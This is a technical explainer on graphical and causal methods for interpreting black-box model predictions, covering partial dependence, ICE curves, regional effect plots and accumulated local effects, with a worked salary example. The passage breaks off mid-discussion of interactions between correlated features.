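# Graphical and causal methods for explaining machine learning predictions

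## What it means to show a feature's influence on a prediction

Graphical and causal methods for explaining machine learning predictions show how the output of a trained model depends on each of its inputs. Some plot the prediction as a curve against one input. Others split a single prediction into shares, one per input. Analysts use these methods when a model is too complicated for them to see what an input does from the formula alone. *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2021) applies such methods to models of loan approval, diabetes progression, and the COMPAS risk scores that judges in nine US states consult in bail decisions.

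The methods often disagree, sometimes even about whether an input raises or lowers the prediction. Much of the disagreement comes from what values each method gives the other inputs when one input changes.

### The model as a function

A model here is a function f that takes a list of features x = (x₁, …, x_d) and returns a number f(x). A feature is one input variable, such as income or temperature, and the output might be a salary or the probability that a tumour is malignant. A training algorithm adjusts f until its outputs are close to the known outcomes in a set of past cases. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts no condition on the internal structure of f, which may be a neural network or a large collection of decision trees.

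In the black-box setting, the person explaining the model can query it with any inputs and record the predictions, but makes no use of its inner workings. The same method then works on any kind of model. People accept black boxes because they predict well, though the margin can be thin. In a comparison in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the black box reached an AUC of 0.917 and a model simple enough to interpret directly reached 0.900. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.)

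An accurate model can still lead to harmful decisions. *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (Zhao and Hastie, 2019) cites an algorithm that learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. These patients died less often because hospital policy was to send them straight to intensive care, where they received better treatment. A hospital that sent them home because of their low predicted risk could have put them in danger.

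A local explanation addresses one prediction, for example why one applicant's score is 5 when the average is 0. A global explanation describes the model's general behaviour, usually by averaging over many cases.

A feature can influence a prediction without influencing the real outcome. Zhao and Hastie, drawing on earlier work by Jiang and Owen, distinguish three senses in which a variable can be important: changing it may change the model's output, it may make the predictions more accurate, or changing it may change the real outcome. If a model relied on grey hair to predict heart disease, dyeing a patient's hair would lower the predicted risk without changing the actual risk.

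### Three distributions for the other features

Suppose an analyst plots predicted salary against parental income, and the model also takes school funding as an input. The analyst must choose a value for school funding at every point on the curve. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, call this the fundamental problem of univariate explanations, which vary one feature at a time. Holding the other features fixed can be unrealistic and is sometimes arithmetically impossible. For example, a country's GDP per capita cannot change if its GDP and population both stay the same.

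Watson compares three distributions from which the missing values could come. Here x_S denotes the studied feature and x_C denotes all the others.

- The marginal distribution, p(x_C), is how the other features vary across the whole data, whatever value the studied feature takes. If the studied feature is age and the analyst sets it to 15, the number of grandchildren still varies as it does in the whole population, and the model receives queries about teenage grandmothers.
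- The conditional distribution, p(x_C | x_S), is how the other features vary among cases where the studied feature is observed to have the given value. Among people who really are 15, the number of grandchildren is zero.
- The interventional distribution, p(x_C | do(x_S)), is how the other features vary once someone sets the studied feature from outside. If a teacher adds ten points to a student's grade, the hours that the student spent studying stay as they were, even though students with high grades have on average studied longer.

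Authors use these names differently. Sarpong and Commey, like several others, call the marginal distribution "interventional", reasoning that overwriting a model's input is itself an intervention. Watson uses the word only for distributions that follow from a causal graph, which is what it means from here on.

### Causal graphs and the do() operator

Data alone can supply the marginal and conditional distributions, but the interventional distribution also requires assumptions about what causes what. In *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026) describe causal questions as questions about what would happen to an outcome if a particular exposure were changed, and they recommend causal graphs to make the assumptions behind an answer explicit. A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each of its direct effects, and no chain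 of arrows leads back to its own start. The direct causes of a variable are called its parents. In the graph "hours studied → grade", hours studied is the only parent of grade.

A structural equation adds the quantities. It gives a variable as a function of its parents plus noise, the noise standing for everything the graph leaves out. Zhao and Hastie use

grade = α + β × (hours studied) + noise.

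One more hour of study raises the grade by β on average. A teacher could also regress hours on grades and use the result to estimate how long a student had studied. This reversed equation is not structural, because giving a student extra points would not make them study longer.

The operator do(X = x), introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, represents an intervention. It replaces the structural equation for X with the constant x and leaves every other equation unchanged. On the graph, it removes all arrows into X. For example, do(grade = 90) removes the arrow from hours to grade, and the distribution of hours stays the same. Observing a grade of 90 removes no arrow, so the grade still carries information about the hours. *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM* (2023) points out that the conditional and interventional distributions are the same for a variable with no causal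 parents.

In a graph, a confounder is a common cause of two variables. Age, for example, causes both grey hair and the need for reading glasses, so the two tend to occur together although neither affects the other. A mediator lies on a path from cause to effect. In the pneumonia records, intensive care was a mediator because asthma led to intensive care, which led to survival.

### A salary model with numbers

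Loftus and colleagues illustrate their method with parental income P, school funding F and a graduate's starting salary. Their equations are curved. A linear version with invented numbers keeps the arithmetic short:

- P has mean 0 and variance 1.
- F = 2P + U, where the noise U has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of P.
- The model's prediction is f(P, F) = 3F − P.

A value of 0 means average, so P = 1 means that the parents' income is one standard deviation above average. Higher parental income leads to better-funded schools. The model predicts a higher salary for graduates of better-funded schools and, at equal funding, a slightly lower salary for children of richer parents. The average prediction is 0. The person whose prediction we want to explain has P = 1 and F = 2, so the model predicts 3 × 2 − 1 = 5.

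The graph has three arrows: P → F, P → prediction and F → prediction. Loftus and colleagues use the term "explanatory causal model" for a causal model like this one, whose variables are the features and the prediction. The graph does not include the salary the graduate actually goes on to earn.

The three distributions differ even in this small model. For normally distributed P and U, the table shows the distribution of the other feature and the average prediction when the studied feature has this person's value.

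| | Marginal | Conditional | Interventional |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, when P = 1 | mean 0, variance 5 | mean 2, variance 1 | mean 2, variance 1 |
| Average prediction | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| P, when F = 2 | mean 0, variance 1 | mean 0.8, variance 0.2 | mean 0, variance 1 |
| Average prediction | 6 | 5.2 | 6 |

P has no parents in the graph, so observing P = 1 and setting P = 1 give the same result, and only the marginal column differs. For F, observing and setting give different results, because good funding is evidence of rich parents. The covariance of P and F is 2 and the variance of F is 5, so the expected value of P given F = 2 is 2/5 × 2 = 0.8. If a government sets school funding by decree, parents don't become richer, so under do(F = 2) parental income keeps its marginal distribution.

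P is also a confounder of F and the prediction. Raising one person's school funding by a unit raises the prediction by 3, but when we compare people whose schools differ by one unit of funding, their predictions differ on average by 3 − 0.4 = 2.6. The 0.4 discrepancy arises because people at better-funded schools tend to have richer parents. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) also splits an observed difference into a causal part and a spurious part due to correlation. In its example on gender and low income, the observed gap was about 19%, and the direct effect of gender made up about 16% under the assumed causal graph.

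### Total, direct and indirect effects

Parental income affects the prediction both directly and through school funding. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; the paper dates from 2001) gives definitions that separate these two effects. Let F(p) be the funding a person would have if parental income were p, and suppose income changes from p* to p.

- The total effect is f(p, F(p)) − f(p*, F(p*)). Income changes and funding responds.
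- The natural direct effect is f(p, F(p*)) − f(p*, F(p*)). Income changes, but funding stays where it was at the start.
- The natural indirect effect is f(p*, F(p)) − f(p*, F(p*)). The income that enters the model stays at its starting value, while funding moves as if income had changed.

In the salary model, one more unit of P has a direct effect of −1 on the prediction, which is the coefficient of P in f. Its indirect effect is 2 × 3 = 6, since a unit of income raises funding by two units, each of which adds 3 to the prediction. The total effect is 6 − 1 = 5.

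The same reasoning gives three curves for the person with P = 1 and F = 2. This person's noise U is 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, and it stays at 0 because a change in parental income would not alter the other factors that shaped the school's budget. Funding is therefore F(p) = 2p, and the total curve is 3 × 2p − p = 5p. The direct curve holds funding at 2, which gives 6 − p. The indirect curve holds the model's input P at 1 and sets funding to 2p, which gives 6p − 1.

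| P set to p | Total: 5p | Direct: 6 − p | Indirect: 6p − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −5 | 7 | −7 |
| 0 | 0 | 6 | −1 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 11 |

All three curves meet at p = 1, the person's real parental income, where nothing has changed and the prediction is 5. As p increases, the direct curve falls while the other two rise. Higher parental income therefore lowers this person's predicted salary if school funding is held fixed, but raises it if funding changes in response.

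Direct and indirect effects can also have opposite signs in real cases. Pearl discusses a birth-control pill suspected of causing thrombosis. The pill also prevents pregnancies, which encourage thrombosis, so its indirect effect is protective. Which effect matters depends on the decision. Under a US court ruling that Pearl quotes, employment discrimination depends on the direct effect, meaning whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of another race and everything else had been equal. For a drug whose side effect leads patients to take aspirin, Pearl recommends using the total effect to judge the drug's benefit to a population with its existing habits.

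Three complications limit how far the sum 5 = −1 + 6 generalizes. The first is that direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in linear models, but not in general. If the prediction is instead the product P × F, F is still 2P, and P moves from 1 to 2, the total effect is 8 − 2 = 6, but the direct and indirect effects are 2 each. The remaining 2 arises only when both inputs change together. Pearl's general formula gives the total effect as the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse move, from 2 back to 1, which here is 2 − (−4) = 6.

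A feature can affect a prediction even if it is not an input to the model. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) shows this for a model that uses only a second feature, which the first one causes. If the salary model were f = 3F, parental income would have no direct effect but an indirect effect of 6.

The division between direct and indirect effects also depends on which variables the analyst puts in the graph. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) uses the example of an image classifier and the concept "young". If the graph contains no other concept, the whole effect of youth on the prediction is direct. Adding grey hair and glasses makes part of the effect indirect, and none of it is direct once the graph includes every visible physical feature. The total effect is the same in each case, which is a good reason to prefer it when the variables are concepts the analyst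 has chosen. The choice of variables is less of a problem for the salary model, because its list of inputs is fixed and the direct effect of P therefore follows from f alone.

### Four answers

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for leaving the other features as they are when changing one. They distinguish a person's true features from the algorithm's inputs. Changing one input doesn't change the others, whatever the causal relations in the world, so the remaining inputs should follow their marginal distribution. This also qualifies the criticism in *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI* (2026) that common global methods capture only associations. The criticism is fair when the question is about causes in the world, but within the algorithm, changing an input does cause the output to change.

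The drawback is extrapolation, which means querying a model on combinations of features unlike any it was trained on. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of a model with three features, the third of which is the product of the other two. Changing one feature alone breaks that relationship, so the prediction depends on how the model happens to behave where it has seen no data. In the salary model, setting P = 3 for our person while funding stays at 2 would require noise of −4, four standard deviations from its mean. The formula 3F − P still returns 3, but a collection of decision trees trained on realistic cases would have had almost no similar examples on which to base a prediction.

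Loftus and colleagues warn instead that an explanation that ignores causal relations among the features may be irrelevant or misleading for real-world purposes. Someone considering a policy that raises parents' incomes needs to know that school funding would rise as a result. Watson declines to rank the distributions and calls each "the right answer to a different question". An auditor who wants to know what a model has learned can use the marginal distribution, while a planner needs the interventional one. The conditional distribution suits cases where impossible inputs would mislead and nobody knows the causal relations. Watson's view seems right for the salary model, where −1 and 5 are both correct effects of parental income, but it means that anyone who reports such a number has to state which question it answers. Sarpong and Commey similarly conclude from their survey that no way of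 attributing a prediction to its features is free of assumptions.

The methods in use give four main answers to the question of what the other features should do:

- Hold them fixed at their recorded values while the studied feature varies, as partial dependence plots do.
- Stay near the data, by measuring small changes in the prediction only on cases that already lie close to the value in question.
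- Follow the graph, by setting the studied feature and letting the others respond according to an explanatory causal model, as in a causal dependence plot.
- Fit a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one around a single case, as LIME does with randomly perturbed inputs.

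## Holding the other features fixed: partial dependence and individual curves

The simplest way to find the two coefficients of the salary model f(P, F) = 3F − P without seeing the formula is to change one input and hold the other fixed. A partial dependence plot (PDP) extends this experiment to a whole dataset by plotting the average prediction as one feature varies and the others keep their recorded values.

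### Why change one input alone

Suppose the model ignored parental income, so that f = 3F. An auditor who changed P and left F alone would get a flat line, which correctly shows that the function does not use P. If the auditor instead compared people with different recorded incomes, or let funding respond to income, the slope would be 6, all of it from the model's use of F.

Changing one input alone also requires no causal knowledge. The auditor needs the model and some data, but doesn't need to know whether income affects funding. In an additive model like this one, the partial dependence slope doesn't even depend on the population. If a government stopped parental income from affecting school funding, the total effect of income on the prediction would fall from 5 to −1, but the slope would stay at −1 because the model would be unchanged.

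In some applications, the inputs vary independently. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, study models that engineers fit to a limited number of computationally demanding simulations and then use in place of the simulator. An engineer exploring designs chooses the inputs, so any value of one can reasonably be combined with any value of another.

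### From the formula to the plot

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, introduced partial dependence as a way to interpret boosted trees, which are models that add up many small decision trees, and noted that it works for any black box. For a studied feature x_S and the remaining features x_C, the partial dependence function is

PD(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_C)] = ∫ f(x_S, x_C) p(x_C) dx_C.

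The average runs over the marginal distribution of the other features. Nobody knows that distribution exactly, so in practice the analyst averages over the n rows of a dataset:

PD(x_S) ≈ (1/n) × [f(x_S, x_C⁽¹⁾) + … + f(x_S, x_C⁽ⁿ⁾)],

where x_C⁽ⁱ⁾ stands for the recorded values of the other features in row i. The algorithm has four steps.

1. Choose a grid of m values for the studied feature, for example evenly spaced points or quantiles.
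2. Write the first grid value into the studied feature's column in every row, and leave the other columns as they are.
3. Query the model on the n altered rows and average the n predictions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for the other grid values, then plot the m averages against the grid.

Take three graduates whose recorded values of (P, F) are (1, 2), (0, 1) and (−1, −3). The first is the person from the running example. With a grid of −1, 0 and 1 for parental income, the model returns these predictions:

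| | P set to −1 | P set to 0 | P set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First graduate (F = 2) | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Second graduate (F = 1) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Third graduate (F = −3) | −8 | −9 | −10 |
| Average | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The bottom row is the partial dependence curve, and its slope is −1. Only three of the nine predictions (5, 3 and −8) are for actual graduates. The other six are for invented people who combine one graduate's school with another's parents. The same procedure for school funding gives a slope of 3. Over the whole population, the two curves are −p and 3f, where p and f are the values the analyst sets for P and F.

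Computing the curve takes m × n queries. A grid of 20 values and 1,000 rows requires 20,000 predictions, and a plot of two features on a 20-by-20 grid requires 400,000. Friedman suggests using a subsample of the rows when this takes too long. Decision trees also allow a shortcut that does not go back to the data. At a split on the studied feature, the calculation follows the branch that fits the grid value. At any other split, it follows both branches and weights each by the fraction of training cases that went that way. The shortcut uses the tree's internal structure, so it is not available for a black-box model.

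### What the average recovers

If the studied feature's contribution is simply added to everything else, partial dependence recovers it up to a constant. Let f(x_S, x_C) = g(x_S) + h(x_C). Then

PD(x_S) = E[g(x_S) + h(X_C)] = g(x_S) + E[h(X_C)],

and the last term does not depend on x_S. The curve therefore has exactly the shape of g, only shifted up or down. If the contributions multiply, so that f(x_S, x_C) = g(x_S) × h(x_C), then

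PD(x_S) = g(x_S) × E[h(X_C)],

which is g stretched by a constant factor. Neither proof assumes that the features are independent.

Friedman rejected the conditional distribution because both proofs would fail with it. The average of h(X_C) among cases with a given x_S generally changes with x_S, so the curve would include that change too. In the salary model, the conditional averages are 5p and 2.6f, and neither 5 nor 2.6 is a coefficient of the model.

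In one example, Friedman modeled income using 9,409 questionnaires filled in by shopping-mall customers in the San Francisco Bay Area. The model was purely additive, so the plots completely described each feature's contribution. Predicted income rose with age up to the 45–54 bracket and then fell.

For a product g(x_S)h(x_C), partial dependence recovers the shape of g only if E[h(X_C)] is positive. If it is zero, the curve is flat whatever the shape of g, and if it is negative, the curve is upside down. Liu and Hiabu (2026), in *Beyond Additive Decompositions*, avoid this problem by building a regression model from products of positive one-feature functions. The constant for each product is then positive, so applying partial dependence to each product separately recovers the shape of every factor.

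Most models are neither purely additive nor a single product. They contain interactions, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. Friedman plotted interacting features together, with x_S standing for both. In a model of the titanium content of 13,317 garnets, the prediction depended very little on either gallium or zirconium when the other was at its lowest, and more strongly as the other increased, which two separate curves couldn't have shown. Plotting features together requires knowing which ones to pair, though, and a surface over more than two features is hard to draw.

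### When the average is flat

A simple example of partial dependence failing is the model f = X₁ × X₂, where X₂ is +1 for half the cases and −1 for the other half. The expected value of X₂ is 0, so the partial dependence of X₁ is x₁ × 0 = 0 everywhere.

| X₁ set to | Prediction if X₂ = +1 | Prediction if X₂ = −1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

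When X₁ increases by one unit, every prediction changes by one unit, upwards for half of the cases and downwards for the rest. Someone who saw only the last column would wrongly conclude that the model ignores X₁. A feature's partial dependence curve is flat if the model ignores the feature, but it can also be flat when the model uses it.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed plotting the curves before averaging them. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve for case i is f(x_S, x_C⁽ⁱ⁾) as a function of x_S, with the case's other features held at their recorded values. The partial dependence curve is the average of all the ICE curves. ICE curves need no extra queries, because the partial dependence algorithm already computes every point on them. In the table of graduates, each row is one ICE curve. The first graduate's is 6 − p, the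 same line as that person's direct curve. Friedman had suggested drawing the curves for a few randomly chosen rows and comparing them with the average as a check.

To test the idea, Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome fell by 5 per unit of X₂ if a third feature was negative and rose by 5 otherwise. They then fitted boosted trees to the data. The partial dependence curve for X₂ was almost flat, while the ICE curves formed two clear bundles, one rising and one falling.

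Averaging can also produce a misleading curve that isn't flat. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) illustrates ICE curves with the function sin(x₁ + x₂) + x₁.

Each value of x₂ shifts the wave sideways. If x₂ is spread evenly over a full cycle, the waves cancel and the average is the straight line x₁, although no individual curve is straight. The same survey describes ICE curves as a collection of "ceteris paribus" (all else equal) plots, one for each case.

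### Reading individual curves

ICE curves often start at very different heights, which makes their shapes hard to compare. A centred ICE curve removes the difference by subtracting each curve's own value at a chosen anchor point x*:

centred curve for case i = f(x_S, x_C⁽ⁱ⁾) − f(x*, x_C⁽ⁱ⁾).

All the curves then pass through zero at x*. Goldstein and colleagues found that the best anchor is the feature's lowest or highest observed value. If the anchor is the lowest value, each curve's height at the right-hand edge is the total change in that case's prediction across the feature's range.

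Parallel curves mean the model is additive in the studied feature. The three graduates' curves for parental income are 6 − p, 3 − p and −9 − p. Their heights differ because the graduates' schools had different funding, but when centred at p = −1 they all become the line −(p + 1). The average curve therefore shows the effect of income for each graduate.

Curves that diverge after centring reveal an interaction. Goldstein and colleagues plotted predicted home prices in Boston census tracts against the average age of the homes. The average curve was largely flat, but the centred curves spread both upward and downward. Colouring them by the number of rooms suggested that they diverged because age tended to raise the predicted price in tracts with larger homes and lower it in tracts with smaller ones.

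Crossing curves also prove an interaction, since parallel curves never meet. The model's ranking of the two cases reverses where their curves cross, but the feature doesn't necessarily have opposite effects on them. For example, the lines x and 2x cross at zero, and both rise. Conversely, a rising and a falling curve may start so far apart that they never cross. Identifying opposite effects therefore requires comparing the slopes directly, either on the centred plot or on a plot of each curve's derivative.

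In a trial of treatments for depression, crossing curves suggested that different patients would do better with different treatments. The data covered 156 patients who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a tree-based model to predict depression scores after 15 weeks, then switched the treatment in each patient's record. The average prediction barely changed, but the changes for individual patients ranged from −3 to +3 points, almost 20% of the observed range of scores. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

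A flexible model can fit interactions to noise, so Goldstein and colleagues also devised a visual test. They generated 19 artificial datasets from a model with no interaction between treatment and the other features, refitted the same kind of model to each, and mixed the real plot in with the 19 resulting plots. A viewer who can't tell them apart has a 1-in-20 chance of picking the real one. In the depression trial, the real plot stood out clearly. The same test on a model of white-wine quality gave much weaker evidence that the effect of acidity depended on the other measurements, even though the ICE plot had looked striking.

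In *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict coronary artery disease from 11 features in 1,189 patient records. Some patients' ICE curves were U-shaped, while others moved in one direction only. An average curve can't have both shapes, so a clinician who took it as typical would misjudge how the model treats many patients. The researchers meant the example as a demonstration and did not set aside test data, so some of the variety among the curves may come from overfitting.

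### Grouping the curves into regions

A plot of several thousand ICE curves is nearly unreadable. Goldstein and colleagues drew only a fraction of the curves for their 5,000 wines. Apley (2016) objects in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* that a collection of curves doesn't serve as a main-effect plot, which should show a single curve. Colouring the curves by a feature helps if the analyst already suspects that it is responsible for their differences, but the curves alone do not identify that feature.

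Regional effect plots are a compromise between one curve and thousands. They divide the cases into a few groups with similar curves and draw one average per group. An early version, VINE, clustered the curves by slope and afterwards looked for a rule to describe each cluster. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, showed that the resulting groups could still mix very different curves and that their rules could overlap. Their own method searches for the rules directly:

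1. Centre each ICE curve by subtracting its own mean, so that differences in height don't count.
2. At every grid point, take the squared distance between each curve and the group's average curve, and add up all the distances. The sum measures how badly the average represents the group.
3. For every other feature and every possible threshold, split the cases in two and calculate the sum for both halves.
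4. Keep the split with the smallest combined sum, and repeat within each half until further splits bring little improvement.

For f = X₁ × X₂ with 100 cases and the grid −1, 0, 1, each curve's squared distance from the flat average is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so the sum is 200. Splitting on X₂ gives two groups of identical curves and reduces the sum to 0. The two regional plots are a rising line labelled X₂ = +1 and a falling line labelled X₂ = −1. The reduction in the sum from splitting on a feature also measures how strongly that feature interacts with the studied one.

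Herbinger and colleagues tested REPID on simulated data in which the slope of one feature was 16, 8, 0 or −8, depending on two others. The average slope, 4, matches none of these. REPID's first split used the feature with the stronger interaction and removed 83.5% of the variation among the curves. Further splits on the other feature brought the total to 97.5%.

In a model of survival on the Titanic, the average curve of predicted survival against age fell until about age 20 and then levelled off. The regional plots showed that predicted survival dropped steeply from childhood to adulthood for men in the middle and lower classes. For women, the pattern depended on class and fare, and those in the upper and middle classes had a high predicted chance of survival at any age. The regions accounted for 64% of the variation among the curves, so the regional averages still hide the other 36%.

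REPID finds regions for one feature at a time, so a reader interested in ten features may have to remember ten different ways of dividing the data. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) presented GADGET, which looks for a single set of regions that suits several features at once. In a model of bicycle rentals, for example, the effect of the hour of the day differs between working and non-working days. The paper also added a test that compares the variation among the curves with the variation after refitting the model to shuffled outcomes. Without this test, GADGET sometimes split the data on features that had no real interaction. *Effector* (2024), a Python package, automates much of this work by scoring how much each average curve hides and selecting the features worth splitting.

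### From pictures to measures and models

A common measure of a feature's importance is the standard deviation of its partial dependence curve, which is zero for X₁ in the model X₁ × X₂. In more recent work, Palar and colleagues calculate the standard deviation of each ICE curve and average the results. If X₁ has variance 1, both lines have a standard deviation of 1, so the new measure is 1. Palar and colleagues prove that the older measure never exceeds the new one for additive and multiplicative models. They also report how much importance varies between curves as a sign of interaction. This variation is zero here because the two lines are equally steep, so it can miss an interaction that only reverses the sign of an effect. The paper also uses a correlation measure to examine how interactions change the relationship between input and output.

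*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) uses regions to build a model instead of explaining an existing one. It measures the spread of the local effects in a reference model, splits the data where the spread is large, and fits an additive model in which a feature's curve can differ between regions. It uses partial dependence only to find the regions. The paper acknowledges that correlated features can bias the curves, because the reference model must then extrapolate, but argues that real interactions will still produce a large spread.

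However, detecting an interaction is easier than choosing the right feature to split on. Herbinger and colleagues simulated data in which the slope of x₁ changed sign with x₃, and fitted a neural network 30 times. When the correlation between the two features was 0.7 or less, GADGET with partial dependence always split first on x₃, the correct feature. At a correlation of 0.9, it split first on x₁ in 30% of the runs. A version based on accumulated local effects, which measure small changes in the prediction on cases near each value of the feature, always split first on x₃.

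## Staying close to the data: accumulated local effects

When features are strongly correlated, partial dependence plots extrapolate, because they average in predictions for combinations of feature values that never occur. The salary formula still holds for those combinations, but a flexible model's predictions for them can be almost arbitrary, since training corrects predictions only where there are cases. Accumulated local effects (ALE) plots largely avoid such combinations. They measure small changes in the prediction using cases near each value of the feature, then add up those changes.

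### Predictions where there are no data

Apley, who introduced ALE plots, demonstrated the problem with 200 simulated points. The two features lie along the line x₂ = x₁ between 0 and 1, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.05 added to each. The outcome is exactly x₁ + x₂², so a correct plot shows a straight line for x₁ and a parabola for x₂. No point has x₁ near 0.2 and x₂ near 0.9, but the partial dependence curve for x₁ uses the model's prediction for that combination.

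Apley first fitted a regression tree with 100 leaves, roughly the size that predicted best in cross-validation. The partial dependence curve for x₁ was much too high at small values, because the tree greatly overestimated the outcome where x₁ is small and x₂ is large. The curve for x₂ was too low at small values because the tree made a similar error in the opposite corner. Both ALE curves were close to the truth.

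In a second experiment, Apley added noise to the outcome and fitted a small neural network to each of 50 new datasets. The networks explained about 97% of the variance in cross-validation, close to the theoretical maximum. Many of the partial dependence curves were still too inaccurate to be of much use, while the ALE curves were close to the true effects every time.

Testing a model on held-out cases doesn't reveal this problem, because those cases come from the same narrow band as the training data. In *Model-Agnostic Effects Plots for Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, Grömping (2020) trained two random forests on 2,000 simulated cases whose two features had a correlation of −0.9. Both forests explained 95.3% of the variance in the training data. But on a grid that included the empty corners, their mean squared errors were 336 and 133, compared with 0.04 for a linear model of the correct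 form.

### Marginal plots

One remedy is to average predictions only over cases that really have the value in question. To find the height of the curve at P = 1, the analyst takes the graduates whose parental income is close to 1, leaves their records unchanged and averages their predictions. The result is a marginal plot, a confusing name because it uses the conditional distribution:

M(x_S) = E[f(x_S, X_C) | X_S = x_S].

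The model now receives only realistic inputs, but the curve mixes the effect of the studied feature with those of any correlated features. In the salary model, the marginal plots are the conditional averages, 3 × 2p − p = 5p for parental income and 3f − 0.4f = 2.6f for school funding. The slope for income even has the wrong sign, since the model's coefficient is −1. Statisticians call this error omitted-variable bias, which occurs when a regression leaves out a variable that affects the outcome and is correlated with one that stays in.

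In Apley's tree example, the marginal plots for x₁ and x₂ were nearly the same, although one variable's true effect is linear and the other's is quadratic.

### From small differences to a curve

ALE plots use the same nearby cases as marginal plots, but average changes in the prediction instead of the predictions themselves. If f has a derivative, the definition is

ALE(x_S) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x_S (z, X_C) | X_S = z] dz − constant,

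where the integral runs from just below the lowest observed value up to x_S. The derivative is the effect of a very small change in the studied feature while the others stay fixed. The expectation averages this effect over the cases at z, and the integral adds up the averages. The constant makes the curve's mean over the data zero.

Tree models have no useful derivatives because their predictions change in jumps. In practice, the analyst uses differences across short intervals:

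1. Cut the feature's observed range into K intervals, usually at quantiles so that each contains about the same number of cases.
2. For each case, query the model twice, once with the studied feature at the lower edge of the case's own interval and once with it at the upper edge. Leave the other features at their recorded values.
3. Subtract the first prediction from the second, and average these differences within each interval.
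4. Add up the averages from left to right. The curve's height at the end of the third interval is the sum of the first three averages.
5. Subtract the curve's mean over all cases.

As a formula, the height at the upper edge z_k of interval k, before centring, is

Σⱼ₌₁ᵏ (1/nⱼ) Σᵢ [f(zⱼ, x_C⁽ⁱ⁾) − f(zⱼ₋₁, x_C⁽ⁱ⁾)],

where the inner sum covers the nⱼ cases in interval j.

The table applies steps 1 to 3 to parental income for six graduates, including the three from the partial dependence example. Each interval contains two of the six graduates.

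| P | F | Interval for P | Prediction at lower edge | Prediction at upper edge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −2 | −2 to −1 | −4 | −5 | −1 |
| −1 | −3 | −2 to −1 | −7 | −8 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −1 | −1 to 0 | −2 | −3 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 to 0 | 4 | 3 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 to 1 | 6 | 5 | −1 |

The average difference is −1 in every interval, so the accumulated curve has heights 0, −1, −2 and −3 at P = −2, −1, 0 and 1. Centring assigns each graduate the height at the upper edge of their interval and subtracts the mean of these heights, which is −2. The centred curve has heights 2, 1, 0 and −1, so its points lie on the line −p.

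The predictions in the table range from −8 to 6, mostly because the graduates' schools had different funding. But each graduate's funding is the same in both queries, so it cancels in the subtraction. A marginal plot averages the actual predictions in each interval without subtracting anything. These averages are −6.25, 0.25 and 2.25, so the same six graduates would produce a rising curve.

For school funding, the difference across an interval one unit wide is 3 for every graduate, whatever their parents' income. ALE therefore gives slopes of −1 and 3, the same as partial dependence. Both methods measure direct effects because they hold funding fixed when income changes.

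Like partial dependence, ALE recovers a feature's contribution up to a constant when the model adds that contribution to a function of the other features. If the model multiplies the two instead, ALE is guaranteed to recover the contribution's shape only when the feature is independent of the others, a condition partial dependence doesn't need.

### Cost, and plots of two features

An ALE plot of one feature needs two queries per case, however many intervals there are. For 1,000 cases, that is 2,000 queries, compared with 20,000 for a partial dependence curve on a grid of 20 values. An ALE plot of two features needs four queries per case. Partial dependence on a 50-by-50 grid needs 2,500 per case, or 625 times as many.

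Apley compared the running times of ALE and partial dependence plots on census records of 30,162 people, using boosted trees to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Each single-feature ALE plot took about 9 seconds with 500 intervals, while partial dependence took about 9 minutes with 100 grid values. For a plot of two features, ALE took 15 seconds and partial dependence took 35 minutes. The two methods produced nearly identical curves, so correlated features don't always distort a partial dependence plot.

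An ALE plot of two features is easy to misread because it shows only the interaction that remains after subtracting each feature's own curve. In the census model, when Apley added the curve for hours back to the interaction, the prediction for 75-year-olds rose by about 0.6 on the log-odds scale as weekly hours increased from 35 to 80. The interaction plot alone fell by 0.5 over the same range, which could wrongly suggest that longer hours lowered their predicted chance of a high income. Correlated features also leave some cells of the grid without cases. Apley's software fills each empty cell with the value from the nearest occupied one and marks it with a black rectangle.

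### Interactions between correlated features

Grömping's main criticism of ALE concerns models in which correlated features interact. Her example is the formula

f = 200 + x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂,

where x₁ has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and x₂ has mean 50 and standard deviation 5. One more unit of x₂ changes the prediction by −0.5 + 0.1x₁. Partial dependence averages this over all cases and gives a straight line with slope 0.5, whatever the correlation.

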